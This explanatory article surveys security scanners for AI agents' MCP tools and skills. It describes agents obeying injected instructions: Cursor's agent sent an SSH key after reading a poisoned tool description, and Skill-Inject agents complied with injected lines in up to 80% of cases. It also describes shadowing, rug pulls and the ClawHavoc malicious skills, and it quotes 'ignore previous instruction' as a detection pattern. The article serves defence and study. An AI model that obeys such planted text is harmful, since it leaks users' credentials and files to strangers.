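# Security scanning of AI agents' tools and its relation to prompt injection defences

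## Agents, tools and prompt injection

Security scanning of AI agents' tools means inspecting, usually before use, the programs and instruction files that an AI agent relies on. An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop, with some of its user's permissions. It can open files, search a mailbox or run commands, then read the results and take the next step. Strangers write many of the programs and files it depends on. Since 2025, companies and open-source projects have offered scanners that examine this material and report security findings.

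A scanner is often looking for just a sentence in plain English. A model acts on the text it receives, so anyone who can add to that text has some chance of steering the agent. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. Where a scanner might find such text depends on how text reaches the model.

### How an agent uses a tool

A hypothetical AI office assistant has three ordinary tools. One reads the user's email, one reads files on the user's computer, and one converts currencies. The first two come from suppliers the user knows, but the currency converter comes from a developer the user has never heard of.

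The assistant gets its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an agent discover and call tools offered by a separate program, the MCP server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement. The application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the coding tool Cursor, is the host. It contains one client for each server, and each client passes messages between the host and its server. A local server runs on the user's own machine, and a remote server runs on someone else's.

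Suppose a user asks how much 200 euros is in yen. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the messages that follow. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server replies with a definition of each, containing a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema that formally specifies the parameters the tool accepts (for a currency converter, an amount and two currencies). The host adds these definitions to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its output. The model selects the converter and fills in the arguments. The client sends the call, the server runs its code, and the result goes back into the context, where the model uses it to answer the user or choose another call.

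The model has no access to the converter's code. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it cannot check that a tool does what its description claims, so it generally accepts the description. *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025), by the security company Snyk, adds that descriptions enter the context before the user's request. The converter's description is therefore already in the context even when the user asks about something unrelated.

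The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, but an application can follow the protocol without doing either. The specification also allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It requires clients to distrust annotations, the optional notes on a tool's behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. A host could keep annotations from the model, but it could hardly do the same with descriptions, because the model needs them to choose a tool.

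### Skills and marketplaces

An agent can also learn a task from a skill, a folder of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, which the company made an open standard in December 2025. A skill loads in stages. At startup, the agent loads only the name and short description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill by the Agent Skills standard's estimate (a token is a word or part of one). When a task seems to call for the skill, the agent reads all of its main file, SKILL.md, for which the standard recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens. It opens other files only if it needs them. The agent can also run a bundled script without reading it, so some of what a skill does may never enter the model's context.

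People find servers and skills in marketplaces and registries, which are online catalogues similar to app stores. GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs a registry from which developers can add an MCP server in one click. Other catalogues list thousands of servers. Zhao and colleagues cite one of them, MCP.so, for a figure of more than 16,000 publicly available servers by August 2025. They write that most servers come from community developers and, citing earlier work, that the catalogues had yet to establish robust auditing. Use has grown a good deal since. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits had passed 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated builds can inflate download counts, so this figure is a poor guide to how many people use MCP.

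Installation usually takes little effort. For many servers, the user copies a block of settings from a web page into the host's configuration file, and most hosts then start the server at every launch without further confirmation. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and to audit the rest thoroughly. This advice is sensible, but following it takes time and expertise that many users lack.

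### Why a model cannot tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who tries to get a shop's chatbot to break the shop's rules. It is indirect when the attacker's instructions arrive in content that the agent reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may treat that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

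Databases once had a similar weakness. A website that pastes a visitor's entry into a database query lets the visitor write part of the query, and attackers have used this trick, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer sets the structure of the query first and the database engine then treats whatever the visitor types as a value, never as a command.

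Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell where the command stops and the value starts. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, and a model's training teaches it to follow instructions wherever they appear. The operator's rules, the user's request, the converter's description and the body of an email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it encourages people to expect a similar fix, whereas *Adaptive Evaluation* places prompt injection and SQL injection in the same family. Both sources agree that nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models.

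Developers can also mark the boundary by putting untrusted text between special markers, labelling it as a document, warning the model about it, or training the model to give it less weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers, labels and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In measurements cited by *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to maintain that separation. A long series of broken defences supports this conjecture but does not prove it.

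Unlike the recruiter's CV, a tool description or skill is supposed to influence what the agent does. A perfect filter could in principle strip all instructions from a CV, because nobody wants them there. But the same researchers note that agents need to take on new instructions as they work, and that MCP descriptions and skills depend on this. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide which instructions it should follow.

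### Three routes for injected text

Injected text can reach the office assistant through a tool's description, a skill, or the result of a tool call. These routes differ in who writes the text and when the model reads it.

The converter's malicious instructions reach the model through the tool's description. The description opens by accurately saying that the tool converts an amount at the day's rate. Further down, the developer has added a requirement that, before any conversion, the model must open a private file where the user keeps passwords and copy its contents into a spare parameter innocuously named "note". The converter can't access that file, but the assistant can, through a legitimate file-reading tool. If the model complies, the developer receives the passwords, and the user still gets a correct figure in yen.

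A skill can carry the same sort of instruction, and it is harder to spot there than in an invoice because the rest of the file is instructions too. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 23 skills and 202 pairings of an injection with a user's task. One of the skills helps an agent make presentations, and its design principles include an instruction to upload a copy of each changed file to a "central server" as a backup. The same wording could be legitimate or malicious, depending on who runs the server. If the user's employer runs it, the agent ought to comply, but if a stranger runs it, complying gives away the company's documents.

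Schmotz and colleagues found that the agents they tested carried out the injected instructions in up to 80% of cases. They also tried a set of plainly harmful instructions five times each, varying the skill, the position of the line and the user's task. For most models, more than half of these instructions succeeded at least once. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest ones. However, the backup line is just as ambiguous to a more capable model that does not know who owns the server.

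Tool results are the third route for prompt injection. Zhao and colleagues treat poisoned descriptions and poisoned outputs as separate categories of attack, since a server with a harmless description can still return something harmful when the agent calls it. In one of their examples, a tool books a flight correctly, then adds to its reply an instruction to book a particular hotel as well. The server need not be malicious. The assistant's email reader delivers whatever people have sent, which may include a message containing instructions for the model. In that case the email reader is working correctly, and the harmful text comes from someone with no connection to its supplier.

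Some attacks use none of these routes. A malicious local server can run harmful code on the user's machine as soon as it starts, without having to manipulate a model's behaviour. Scanners also look for such code, and can apply methods that security firms have long used on ordinary software.

### Tool poisoning and the first scanner

The converter is modelled on a real demonstration. On 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, a company that develops security products for agents, published *MCP Security Notification*. They gave the name "tool poisoning" to prompt injection in a tool's description. Their example was a tool that adds two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and to pass both in an extra parameter.

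Once connected to the tool, Cursor's agent read the files and sent them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view did not display the key the agent was about to send. User confirmation offers little protection when the dialog omits such information. *MCP Tool Poisoning* (2025), a post on Beurer-Kellner's own site, describes the same problem with tool descriptions, which influence a model's choices but which users typically never see.

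A second experiment used two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that again offered to add numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule that all emails had to go to an address the attacker controlled. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the message went to the attacker instead. In this attack, called shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool, because the tool's description was already in the context. In the office assistant, the converter's description could contain a similar rule about the file reader, which would apply even when nobody used the converter.

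Invariant Labs also warned of the rug pull, a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. A server can send a harmless description at installation and replace it with a poisoned one a week later. The software package itself can also change. Zhao and colleagues found that some installation settings make the host fetch the latest version at every launch, so users may be running different code from the code they reviewed.

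Invariant's experiments were demonstrations that used one client and purpose-built tools, and the notification doesn't report how often the attacks failed. The company also had a product to sell. Others soon took up the problem. Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, wrote about rug pulls, shadowing and tool poisoning on 9 April. He attributed them to an old weakness: a model will trust any source of convincing text. Later that year, Zhao and colleagues built their own malicious servers and tested them on a range of hosts and models. The attacks were broadly effective, though success depended on the host's design, the model's safety training and the user's alertness.

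On 11 April, ten days after the disclosure, Invariant Labs released a free, open-source scanner. According to the company's *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the scanner collects the descriptions from a user's installed servers and checks them for poisoning, shadowing and later changes.

If the user of the office assistant had run such a scanner on the day of installation, it could have examined the converter's description as the server sent it that day. It could also have examined the text of any installed skill, though that text would not have shown who owns the backup server. It could not have examined the following Tuesday's email, which did not exist yet.

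## How scanners check MCP servers and tool descriptions

An MCP server has to send its tool definitions to a host before any agent can use its tools. A scanner can connect in the host's place, collect the same definitions and look for signs of an attack. In April 2025, Invariant Labs built MCP-Scan to do this, and its successor, Agent Scan from the security company Snyk, still does.

### A scan of the currency converter

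Suppose the user of the office assistant runs Agent Scan after installing the currency converter. The scanner first looks for the configuration files in which hosts list their servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, give an example of such a file, in which the entry for a local server contains the command that starts it and the entry for a remote server contains a web address. Entries can also hold the credentials a server needs.

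Agent Scan checks the usual locations for more than a dozen agents, but it doesn't find every server. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a copy of the scanner's recent documentation on a chat application's website, lists the gaps in a table. In Claude Desktop, for example, the scanner finds servers in the user's own settings but not those that come inside extensions. If the converter had come in an extension, the scan would have skipped it, and the user might have mistaken a clean report for approval of the converter.

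The scanner then connects to each server it has found. It contacts remote servers at their addresses, but to reach a local server it has to run the command in the configuration file, which starts the server's code on the user's machine. Agent Scan shows the user each command and asks for approval before running it. If the user declines, the server doesn't start, and the scanner records the refusal as an error.

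Once connected, the scanner requests the tool list, and the converter replies with its definition, including the instruction to copy the user's passwords into the spare parameter "note". The scanner also collects any prompts (text templates that the server offers) and resources (documents or other data). It doesn't need to run a conversion to do this. Users who want to judge the text themselves can run the "inspect" command, which prints the descriptions without analysing them.

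The scanner runs some checks on the user's machine and sends the definitions to the company's online service for the rest. In the original version, that service used Invariant Labs' own models to identify malicious instructions. Such models can detect mismatches like the currency converter's request for a password file, which has nothing to do with currency.

Finally, the scanner prints a report. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the codes that MCP-Scan used, and Agent Scan kept similar codes up to version 0.5. The converter would probably get E001, the code for a prompt injection in a tool description, with advice to deactivate the tool immediately. Snyk has demonstrated such a result on a poisoned server that it wrote itself, but a planted example is weak evidence of how many real attacks the scanner would catch.

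If the user has put the converter on MCP-Scan's whitelist, the report shows it in green even when the scanner detects a problem. A different code means that the scanner couldn't reach the online service and the scan has not worked as the user expects.

Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* documentation describes the scan as a static check that runs only when the user starts it. MCP-Scan stored a hash of each tool definition so that later scans could detect changes (tool pinning). It also had a separate proxy mode for monitoring live traffic.

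### What the different checks detect

The simplest check searches for fixed patterns, as Li and Gao's scanner MCPInspect does. Li and Gao started with the phrase "ignore previous instruction" and split it into a verb, an adjective and a noun. They listed synonyms for each word, then combined the lists to produce variants such as "ignore earlier command". A second list contained labels that strongly attract a model's attention, such as "important" in angle brackets. MCPInspect uses both lists to find suspicious descriptions.

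Many security products use patterns written in YARA, a rule language that malware analysts use to describe suspicious text or bytes in a file. YARA rules are fast and give the same result every time, and a reviewer can see exactly what triggered them. But they can't take meaning into account. The converter's instruction to open a file and copy its contents into "note" is ordinary English and contains none of the phrases from Li and Gao's first list. A rule that looked for references to passwords might catch it but would also flag a legitimate password manager.

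Pattern rules are better suited to finding hidden characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters that take up no visible space and others that look identical to familiar letters. An attacker can use them to add text to a description that a person won't notice on screen but the model still receives. Software can detect these characters by their numbers, however they look. The small scanner on SkillSafe's web page *The Threat Is Real* checks tool definitions for Unicode obfuscation, among other patterns. Some writing systems and emoji need invisible characters, so their presence isn't proof of an attack, but an English description of a currency converter rarely needs them.

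Another check gathers the tool names from all the user's servers, then searches each tool's description for names that belong to a different server. Invariant Labs gives such references their own code, E002, because it holds that servers should be self-contained. The check could catch a shadowing attack in which the converter's description named the assistant's email tool and changed where messages went. It works only if the scan covers all the installed servers, since a scan of the converter alone would have no other names to compare. It also wouldn't catch the converter's existing attack, which asks for a file without naming the tool that reads files.

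Scanners use models to detect instruction-like wording in general. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as "safe" and "malicious". An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess whether the description is dangerous. Given the converter's description, a judge can flag that changing euros into yen doesn't require a password file, even if nobody has written a rule about password files.

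A scanner can combine these methods so that the slowest handles the fewest cases. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called MCP-Guard that works in three stages. Pattern rules first block the obvious attacks. A classifier then looks for subtler attacks, using a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. An LLM judge decides the cases that remain uncertain, which also reduces false alarms. MCP-Guard sits between the agent and its tools while they run, so delays matter more than in an occasional scan.

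The attacker's text may influence an LLM judge that reads it, just as it would influence the agent. YARA rules don't have this weakness. According to the documentation for *A.I.G*, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, the developers strengthened its scanning agents against indirect prompt injection in May 2026. Scanners that rely on models therefore need some of the same protections as the agents whose tools they inspect.

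### Three scanner designs

Agent Scan, Cisco's MCP Scanner and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard differ most in what they read. Agent Scan reads the definitions that a running server sends. Snyk describes no step in the process that reads an MCP server's source code, and the scanner doesn't record the contents or results of tool calls. It could report the converter's instruction to copy the passwords, but it wouldn't detect what the developer does with the "note" after receiving it.

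From version 0.6, Agent Scan also replaces the issue codes with scored risk indicators, according to the documentation that TypingMind reproduces. Some indicators concern attacks, such as prompt injection, while others concern what a tool can do, such as exposing private data or destroying something. The office assistant's legitimate file reader could receive a score for access to private data. That score would be correct but would not mean the file reader was malicious, so users have to read the indicator's name as well as the number.

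Cisco's open-source *MCP Scanner* combines three engines that users can run together or separately. One applies YARA rules, and users can add their own. The second is an LLM judge, and the third is Cisco AI Defense, a cloud service. The scanner reads tool definitions, prompts, resources and the general instructions that a server can send when a client connects. It can find servers through configuration files, connect to a single server, or read definitions from a saved file.

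Cisco said it built the scanner because most existing tools focused narrowly on code, while threats to agents often hide in definitions and metadata. This was a fair criticism of conventional code scanners, but MCP-Scan had examined descriptions from the start. Cisco later added a behavioural scan that reads a server's source code and uses a model to check whether the code matches the tool descriptions. When the source code isn't available, Cisco directs users to the three original engines, and the scanner then has much the same limits as Agent Scan.

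The shortest reports from Cisco's scanner list a tool's name and whether it is safe. Longer ones add details or group the results by severity. The result depends on which engines the user has chosen. Most of the commands in Cisco's quick-start guide run only the YARA engine, which matches patterns. The converter could pass that scan and fail one that included the LLM judge.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) checks MCP servers from their source code. The user enters the address of a code repository or uploads an archive of the server's files, and the server doesn't have to be running. An AI agent carries out the analysis, according to *AI Infra Guard*, an earlier version of Tencent's documentation. The scan covers 14 broad categories of risk and applies to skills as well as servers. A.I.G also looks for known vulnerabilities in AI software and tests whether models resist attempts to bypass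 their safety rules. Since June 2026 the platform has calculated its security scores by deduction, so a finding from the server scan presumably lowers the score.

A scan of a repository doesn't cover what the live server sends. If the converter's developer published one version of the code and ran another, the scan would cover only the published one. If the developer published nothing, the user would have no code to submit for scanning. A repository also contains no information about the office assistant's other tools.

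Source code may not fully show even the tool definitions. Li and Gao's MCPInspect, which also extracts tools from source code, could not correctly extract tools that a program added from a list at runtime. A scanner that connects to the server avoids this problem because it receives the finished list. A.I.G's agent may handle such cases better than MCPInspect's fixed extraction rules, but it still has to infer what the program will send.

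Rostamzadeh and colleagues classify MCP-Scan and Cisco's scanner as static defences, which work before execution and do not monitor a running agent. They judged each product by its design and did not test how well it detected attacks.

### Why a legitimate description can resemble an attack

Li and Gao found a tool called "list_emails" in a public catalogue of servers. Its description has a section labelled "Important", with an instruction for the model to remove a message from the inbox using a second tool, "mark_email_as_handled". An attacker who wanted to hide messages from the user might write something very similar, but the developer seems only to have wanted the agent to tidy up after dealing with an email.

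Li and Gao see some risk in tool descriptions. Some hosts can confuse two tools that have the same name on different servers, so a description that calls for another tool may lead the agent to the wrong one. Across four catalogues, their rules flagged 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. They checked these by hand and found that most were demonstrations that developers had published for purposes such as teaching. Five others directed the model to another tool, apparently without their developers realising that the host might confuse the names. The two word lists would miss an attack in different words, so these results don't show that malicious descriptions are rare.

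A rule against instructions in tool descriptions would not solve the problem, because useful descriptions often contain them. Invariant Labs comes close to such a rule in its explanation of code E003, where it writes that tools should not provide the agent "with instructions". But an honest currency converter might tell the model to use three-letter currency codes and to ask the user when "dollars" could mean more than one currency. The model needs this guidance to call the tool correctly.

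A reviewer or LLM judge can check whether an instruction concerns the tool's own job, which distinguishes the guidance on currency codes from the unrelated demand for the password file. This test is less conclusive for "list_emails", because marking a message as handled is a natural part of managing email but goes beyond listing it. The answer depends on what the user wants, and that isn't in the description.

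MCP-Scan deals with some of this uncertainty by separating issues from warnings. Words such as "important", "crucial" and "ignore" produce only a warning, W001, which Invariant Labs describes as a potential threat to keep an eye on. But a developer who writes "important" above a note on currency codes still triggers a warning, and users who see many such warnings may stop reading them.

### Vulnerabilities in server code

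A server can also be dangerous without containing any malicious text. Suppose an honest developer writes a currency converter that inserts the currency code into an operating system command. If the program doesn't check the currency code first, someone can supply a value that makes the computer run an extra command, which is called command injection. The attacker might be a stranger who sends an email that gets the office assistant to call the converter with a harmful value. The converter's description would be accurate, so checking its wording wouldn't reveal the flaw.

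To find such flaws, a scanner has to read the code and trace the input through it. Li and Gao used Semgrep, a program that searches source code for patterns associated with vulnerabilities, then checked whether each flaw was in code that a tool uses. In one server for drawing charts, a tool passed its argument straight to a function that runs text as code. MCPInspect identified 833 servers with vulnerable code, compared with the 18 that had suspicious descriptions. Li and Gao reviewed a sample of 41 servers flagged for vulnerable code by hand and confirmed 37. The gap between 833 and 18 suggests that ordinary programming mistakes are a large part of the problem, though the totals come from different detection methods, and the word lists used on descriptions were probably the weaker method.

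An MCP server without authentication accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. To detect this, a scanner has to inspect the server's code and settings, or try to connect without credentials and see whether the server refuses. Tool descriptions don't reveal the problem, and neither does a successful connection with the user's credentials.

Cisco's YARA engine looks for some conventional flaws as well as suspicious text. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents*, a repost of an article about Cisco's scanners and Amazon's cloud services, lists SQL injection, command injection and hardcoded credentials (passwords or keys written into the code) among the engine's targets. Tencent also covers both kinds of problem and reports that a large-scale scan found more than 4,000 AI security risks and code flaws. Because the total combines the two, it doesn't show how many servers contained malicious text.

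A scanner needs to check a tool's description as well as its code. The malicious converter's code might only accept an amount, two currencies and a note, return the right figure in yen, and log each request, as many honest programs do. The harmful instruction is in the description, where a scanner built to find programming mistakes may not look for it.

### The risks of running a scan

Starting a local server to inspect it runs the server's code, and malicious code can do harm before the scanner receives any tool descriptions. Snyk warns users about this and recommends scanning untrusted servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine or a disposable container. The permission prompt offers some protection, but users have to judge the server before they see any findings, and the command may show little more than a package name.

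The risk this adds depends on when the scan happens. If the converter is already installed, the host probably starts it at every launch, so a scan runs code that has run before. If the user is still deciding whether to install it, the scan may be the first time the converter's code runs on the machine. Scanning source code avoids this danger. Cisco's option of reading saved definitions does too, although someone has to obtain the definitions first.

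When a company uses Agent Scan to check employees' computers in the background, the scans contact remote servers automatically but don't start local ones by default, according to the documentation on TypingMind's site. The company therefore gets no descriptions from servers that run on employees' own machines unless it overrides this safer default with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

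Remote servers pose less risk to the user's computer, but the scanner connects to them using whatever credentials the configuration contains. During interactive scans, recent versions of Agent Scan therefore ask for permission before contacting a remote server. They also refuse to connect to certain addresses from which cloud computers obtain credentials, though this protection still has a gap, according to the documentation.

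Scanning can also send information to the vendor. According to its page on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software, MCP-Scan shared tool names and descriptions with Invariant Labs, which used them for security research. It also attached a persistent anonymous identifier to each user's scans unless the user opted out. Agent Scan now requires a Snyk account and sends more, including details of the agent applications, server configurations and the contents of skills. It removes secrets first, but descriptions of internal tools may still reveal how a company's systems work, so a company might want to review what a scan would send.

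Cisco's scanner leaves more of this choice to the user. *A tool to scan MCP servers and tools for security findings* lists the keys for Cisco's cloud service and for a language model provider as optional, and the YARA engine works without either. The LLM judge, if turned on, sends the descriptions to the chosen model provider, and the cloud engine sends them to Cisco. A user who keeps everything on their own machine therefore usually loses the checks that are best at interpreting ordinary English.

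A.I.G runs on the user's own computer or server, but the agent that analyses the code needs a language model, so whoever hosts that model may receive the code. The platform has no login system. Tencent warns users not to put it on a public network, and AppSec Santa's *AI-Infra-Guard*, a review of the product, repeats the warning for the later release 4.5.0.

The scanner is itself a third-party program with access to configuration files that may contain credentials. Snyk's recommended command downloads the latest version of Agent Scan, so the code can change between scans. A security review in ClawHub's marketplace listing for *Snyk Skill Scanner*, a skill that runs Agent Scan, notes this and recommends choosing a fixed version when users need reproducible results. Fixing the version also gives users time to examine a new version before they run it.

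## How scanners check skills and agent configuration files

A skill is a folder of files, so a scanner can read it without connecting to a server or starting a program. Predicting what an agent will do with those files is harder. A model interprets the instructions in SKILL.md, the computer runs any scripts, and some skills are dangerous only because of how the instructions and scripts work together.

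### Instructions and code in one folder

An analyst can usually work out what a software package does by reading its code. A skill's instructions have no fixed effect, because the result depends on the model, the user's request and the agent's other tools. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that contains no suspicious code but puts the user's SSH keys into the conversation by telling the agent to summarise them and include them in its response.

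Scripts are hard to judge on their own because the same code for uploading files is normal in a backup skill and alarming in a weather skill. To tell the two apart, a scanner has to compare the script with the skill's purpose, which is stated in the skill's prose.

In a preliminary comparison by Liu and colleagues, the conventional code scanners Semgrep and Bandit detected almost none of the threats in skills' written instructions. This is a serious gap because 88.5% of the skills in their study had no scripts. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to.

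### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills in February 2026 and found that 341 were malicious. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov worked with an OpenClaw bot and validated every finding, according to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026).

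Koi attributed 335 of the skills to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, software updaters and ClawHub's own command-line program. Their documentation looked professional, but it included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install other software first. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users got a trojan that could record keystrokes.

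Because the malware was on other websites, the skill itself could look clean. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, examined a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that worked this way. *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026), a VirusTotal blog page that includes its earlier posts on OpenClaw, reports that no engine flagged the skill, whose ZIP file contained almost no code. But VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model, identified the instruction to download and run outside code.

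The six skills outside the main campaign were more varied. Two were working tools for the prediction market Polymarket, with a backdoor among hundreds of lines of ordinary code. Three included requests for users to install a fake authentication program. The last was disguised as a weather tool and sent the contents of an OpenClaw credentials file to an outside website.

Koi kept scanning, and by 16 February its count of malicious skills had risen from 341 to 824. Their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%, as Koi had now checked more than 10,700 skills. Neither figure is a good guide to the number of attackers, since nearly all of the first 341 came from one campaign and VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to a single publisher. Koi had a commercial interest in the findings because it sells software that monitors what employees install, but it published the names of all 341 skills,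 and VirusTotal also reported hundreds of malicious ones.

OpenClaw responded the same month by announcing a partnership with VirusTotal to scan every skill published on ClawHub.

### How many skills are risky

Liu and colleagues had already collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and those whose source had disappeared, then analysed the remaining 31,132 with SkillScan, a scanner they had built.

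SkillScan first checks a skill's instructions and scripts against broad text patterns and runs LLM Guard, an open-source set of checks for things like prompt injection, passwords and invisible characters. If either flags the skill, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the study) reads all of it and gives a verdict. The first stage flagged 12,847 skills, and the model's review reduced these to 8,126, or 26.1% of all skills scanned.

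The study counts a skill as "vulnerable" if it contains deliberate malware, careless programming or anything else that could enable harm, such as unnecessarily broad access to files. Almost half of the 8,126 skills had only low-severity problems. A typical example is a dependency (another package that the skill needs) without a fixed version, which makes a rug pull possible.

The most alarming result was that 5.2% of the skills, or 1,619, were "likely malicious". Liu and colleagues reached this figure by defining 14 patterns, giving each a severity in advance, and assigning every skill the severity of its worst pattern, without judging the intent behind the skill. High-severity patterns include obfuscated code, hidden instructions and the collection of passwords or keys. Downloading a script from the internet and running it is also a high-severity pattern, although some legitimate installers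 do this.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. The others did dangerous things that could have been malicious or merely careless, so it is safer to read the 5.2% as the share of skills with a serious warning sign. The share of malicious skills among all those ever published could have been higher, because 17.3% of the skills in the initial crawl had already disappeared, and marketplaces are more likely to remove malicious skills than harmless ones.

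To test SkillScan, two security researchers labelled 200 skills that the team had not used to develop the patterns. They disagreed on 34 skills and settled these with a third researcher. In the end, they labelled 63 skills as vulnerable. SkillScan caught 52 of the 63 (82.5% recall) and wrongly flagged eight others (86.7% precision). Four of those eight were legitimate security tools that needed access to sensitive material. The test measured how well SkillScan recognised skills that were vulnerable in the wide sense, so it doesn't validate the "likely malicious" label.

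Without the language model, the text patterns had a higher recall, 91.2%, but a precision of only 71.4%. The model removed many false alarms but also dismissed some real problems. SkillScan found prompt injection in just 0.7% of skills, a result that is hard to interpret because both methods have trouble with prose. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompt injection was both rare and difficult to detect.

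### What SkillSpector examines

The chip company NVIDIA based its open-source scanner, SkillSpector, on this research. A user gives it a folder, a ZIP file or the address of a code repository, and it returns a list of findings and a score. SkillSpector's documentation lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, including all 14 patterns from the study, with the same severities.

For Python scripts, SkillSpector builds a syntax tree, a representation of the code that shows which functions it calls and with what arguments. It searches the tree for risky calls, such as "exec" and "eval", which run text as code, and "subprocess", which starts another program. Unlike a plain text search for "exec", this search doesn't match the word in a comment. Neither method can determine whether a call is justified.

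In taint tracking, the scanner marks data from a sensitive source, such as a password or a private file, and follows it through the script to see whether it reaches a risky destination, called a sink. In the malicious weather skill that Koi found, the source was the credentials file and the sink was the request to an outside website. SkillSpector can follow data through intermediate variables, so it can detect a flow even when the script reads and sends the file in separate steps. It rates a flow of credentials to the network as critical, but some legitimate skills need to send credentials. For example, a skill for a paid mapping service has to send the user's key to that service.

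SkillSpector uses YARA rules in a more traditional way than other scanners, which apply them to tool descriptions. It uses them to look for known malware, hacking tools, programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency, and web shells, which let an attacker control a web server remotely.

SkillSpector also checks the packages that a skill depends on. It looks them up in a single query to OSV.dev, a public database of software vulnerabilities, or in a small built-in list when there is no internet connection. It also looks for abandoned packages and for packages whose names closely resemble those of popular ones, a common way to trick people into installing malware.

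Some of the remaining patterns have no equivalent in ordinary software. A skill's trigger is the wording that makes the agent load it. SkillSpector flags triggers that match very common words or replace a built-in command. It also compares the permissions a skill declares with what its code can do, and reports a high-severity finding if a skill declares no network access but contains a network request.

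The optional language model pass stays off until the user configures a model, according to Help Net Security's *SkillSpector*. The model reads the flagged code in context, drops findings it classifies as false alarms and explains the rest. It also checks whether a tool's description matches its code. The prompt includes protections against skills written to manipulate the model.

NVIDIA claims that this pass raises precision to about 87%. This is so close to the study's 86.7% that it may be SkillScan's precision rather than the result of a separate test of SkillSpector, which has many more patterns.

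SkillSpector may miss attacks in languages other than English, and it can't read text in images or analyse compiled or encrypted code. It also doesn't run the skill. With a ClawHavoc skill, it might flag the instruction to download a program, but it wouldn't scan the program itself, which would be outside the skill's folder.

### Working out a score

SkillSpector scores a skill by adding 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low. If the skill contains executable scripts, it multiplies the total by 1.3. It rates scores up to 20 as safe, advises caution from 21 to 50, and recommends "do not install" above 50.

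Suppose the office assistant's user scans a skill for making presentations, which includes a Python script that uploads a copy of each changed file to a backup server. The scan produces three findings:

| Finding | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of a file reach a network request | High | 25 |
| The script sends data to an external address | Medium | 10 |
| A dependency has no fixed version | Low | 5 |
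| **Total** | | **40** |

Because the skill has a script, SkillSpector multiplies its score of 40 by 1.3, giving 52, and recommends against installing it. Without the multiplier, SkillSpector would have advised only caution. The first two findings describe the same upload, so a single action accounts for most of the score. The result would be the same whoever owned the backup server.

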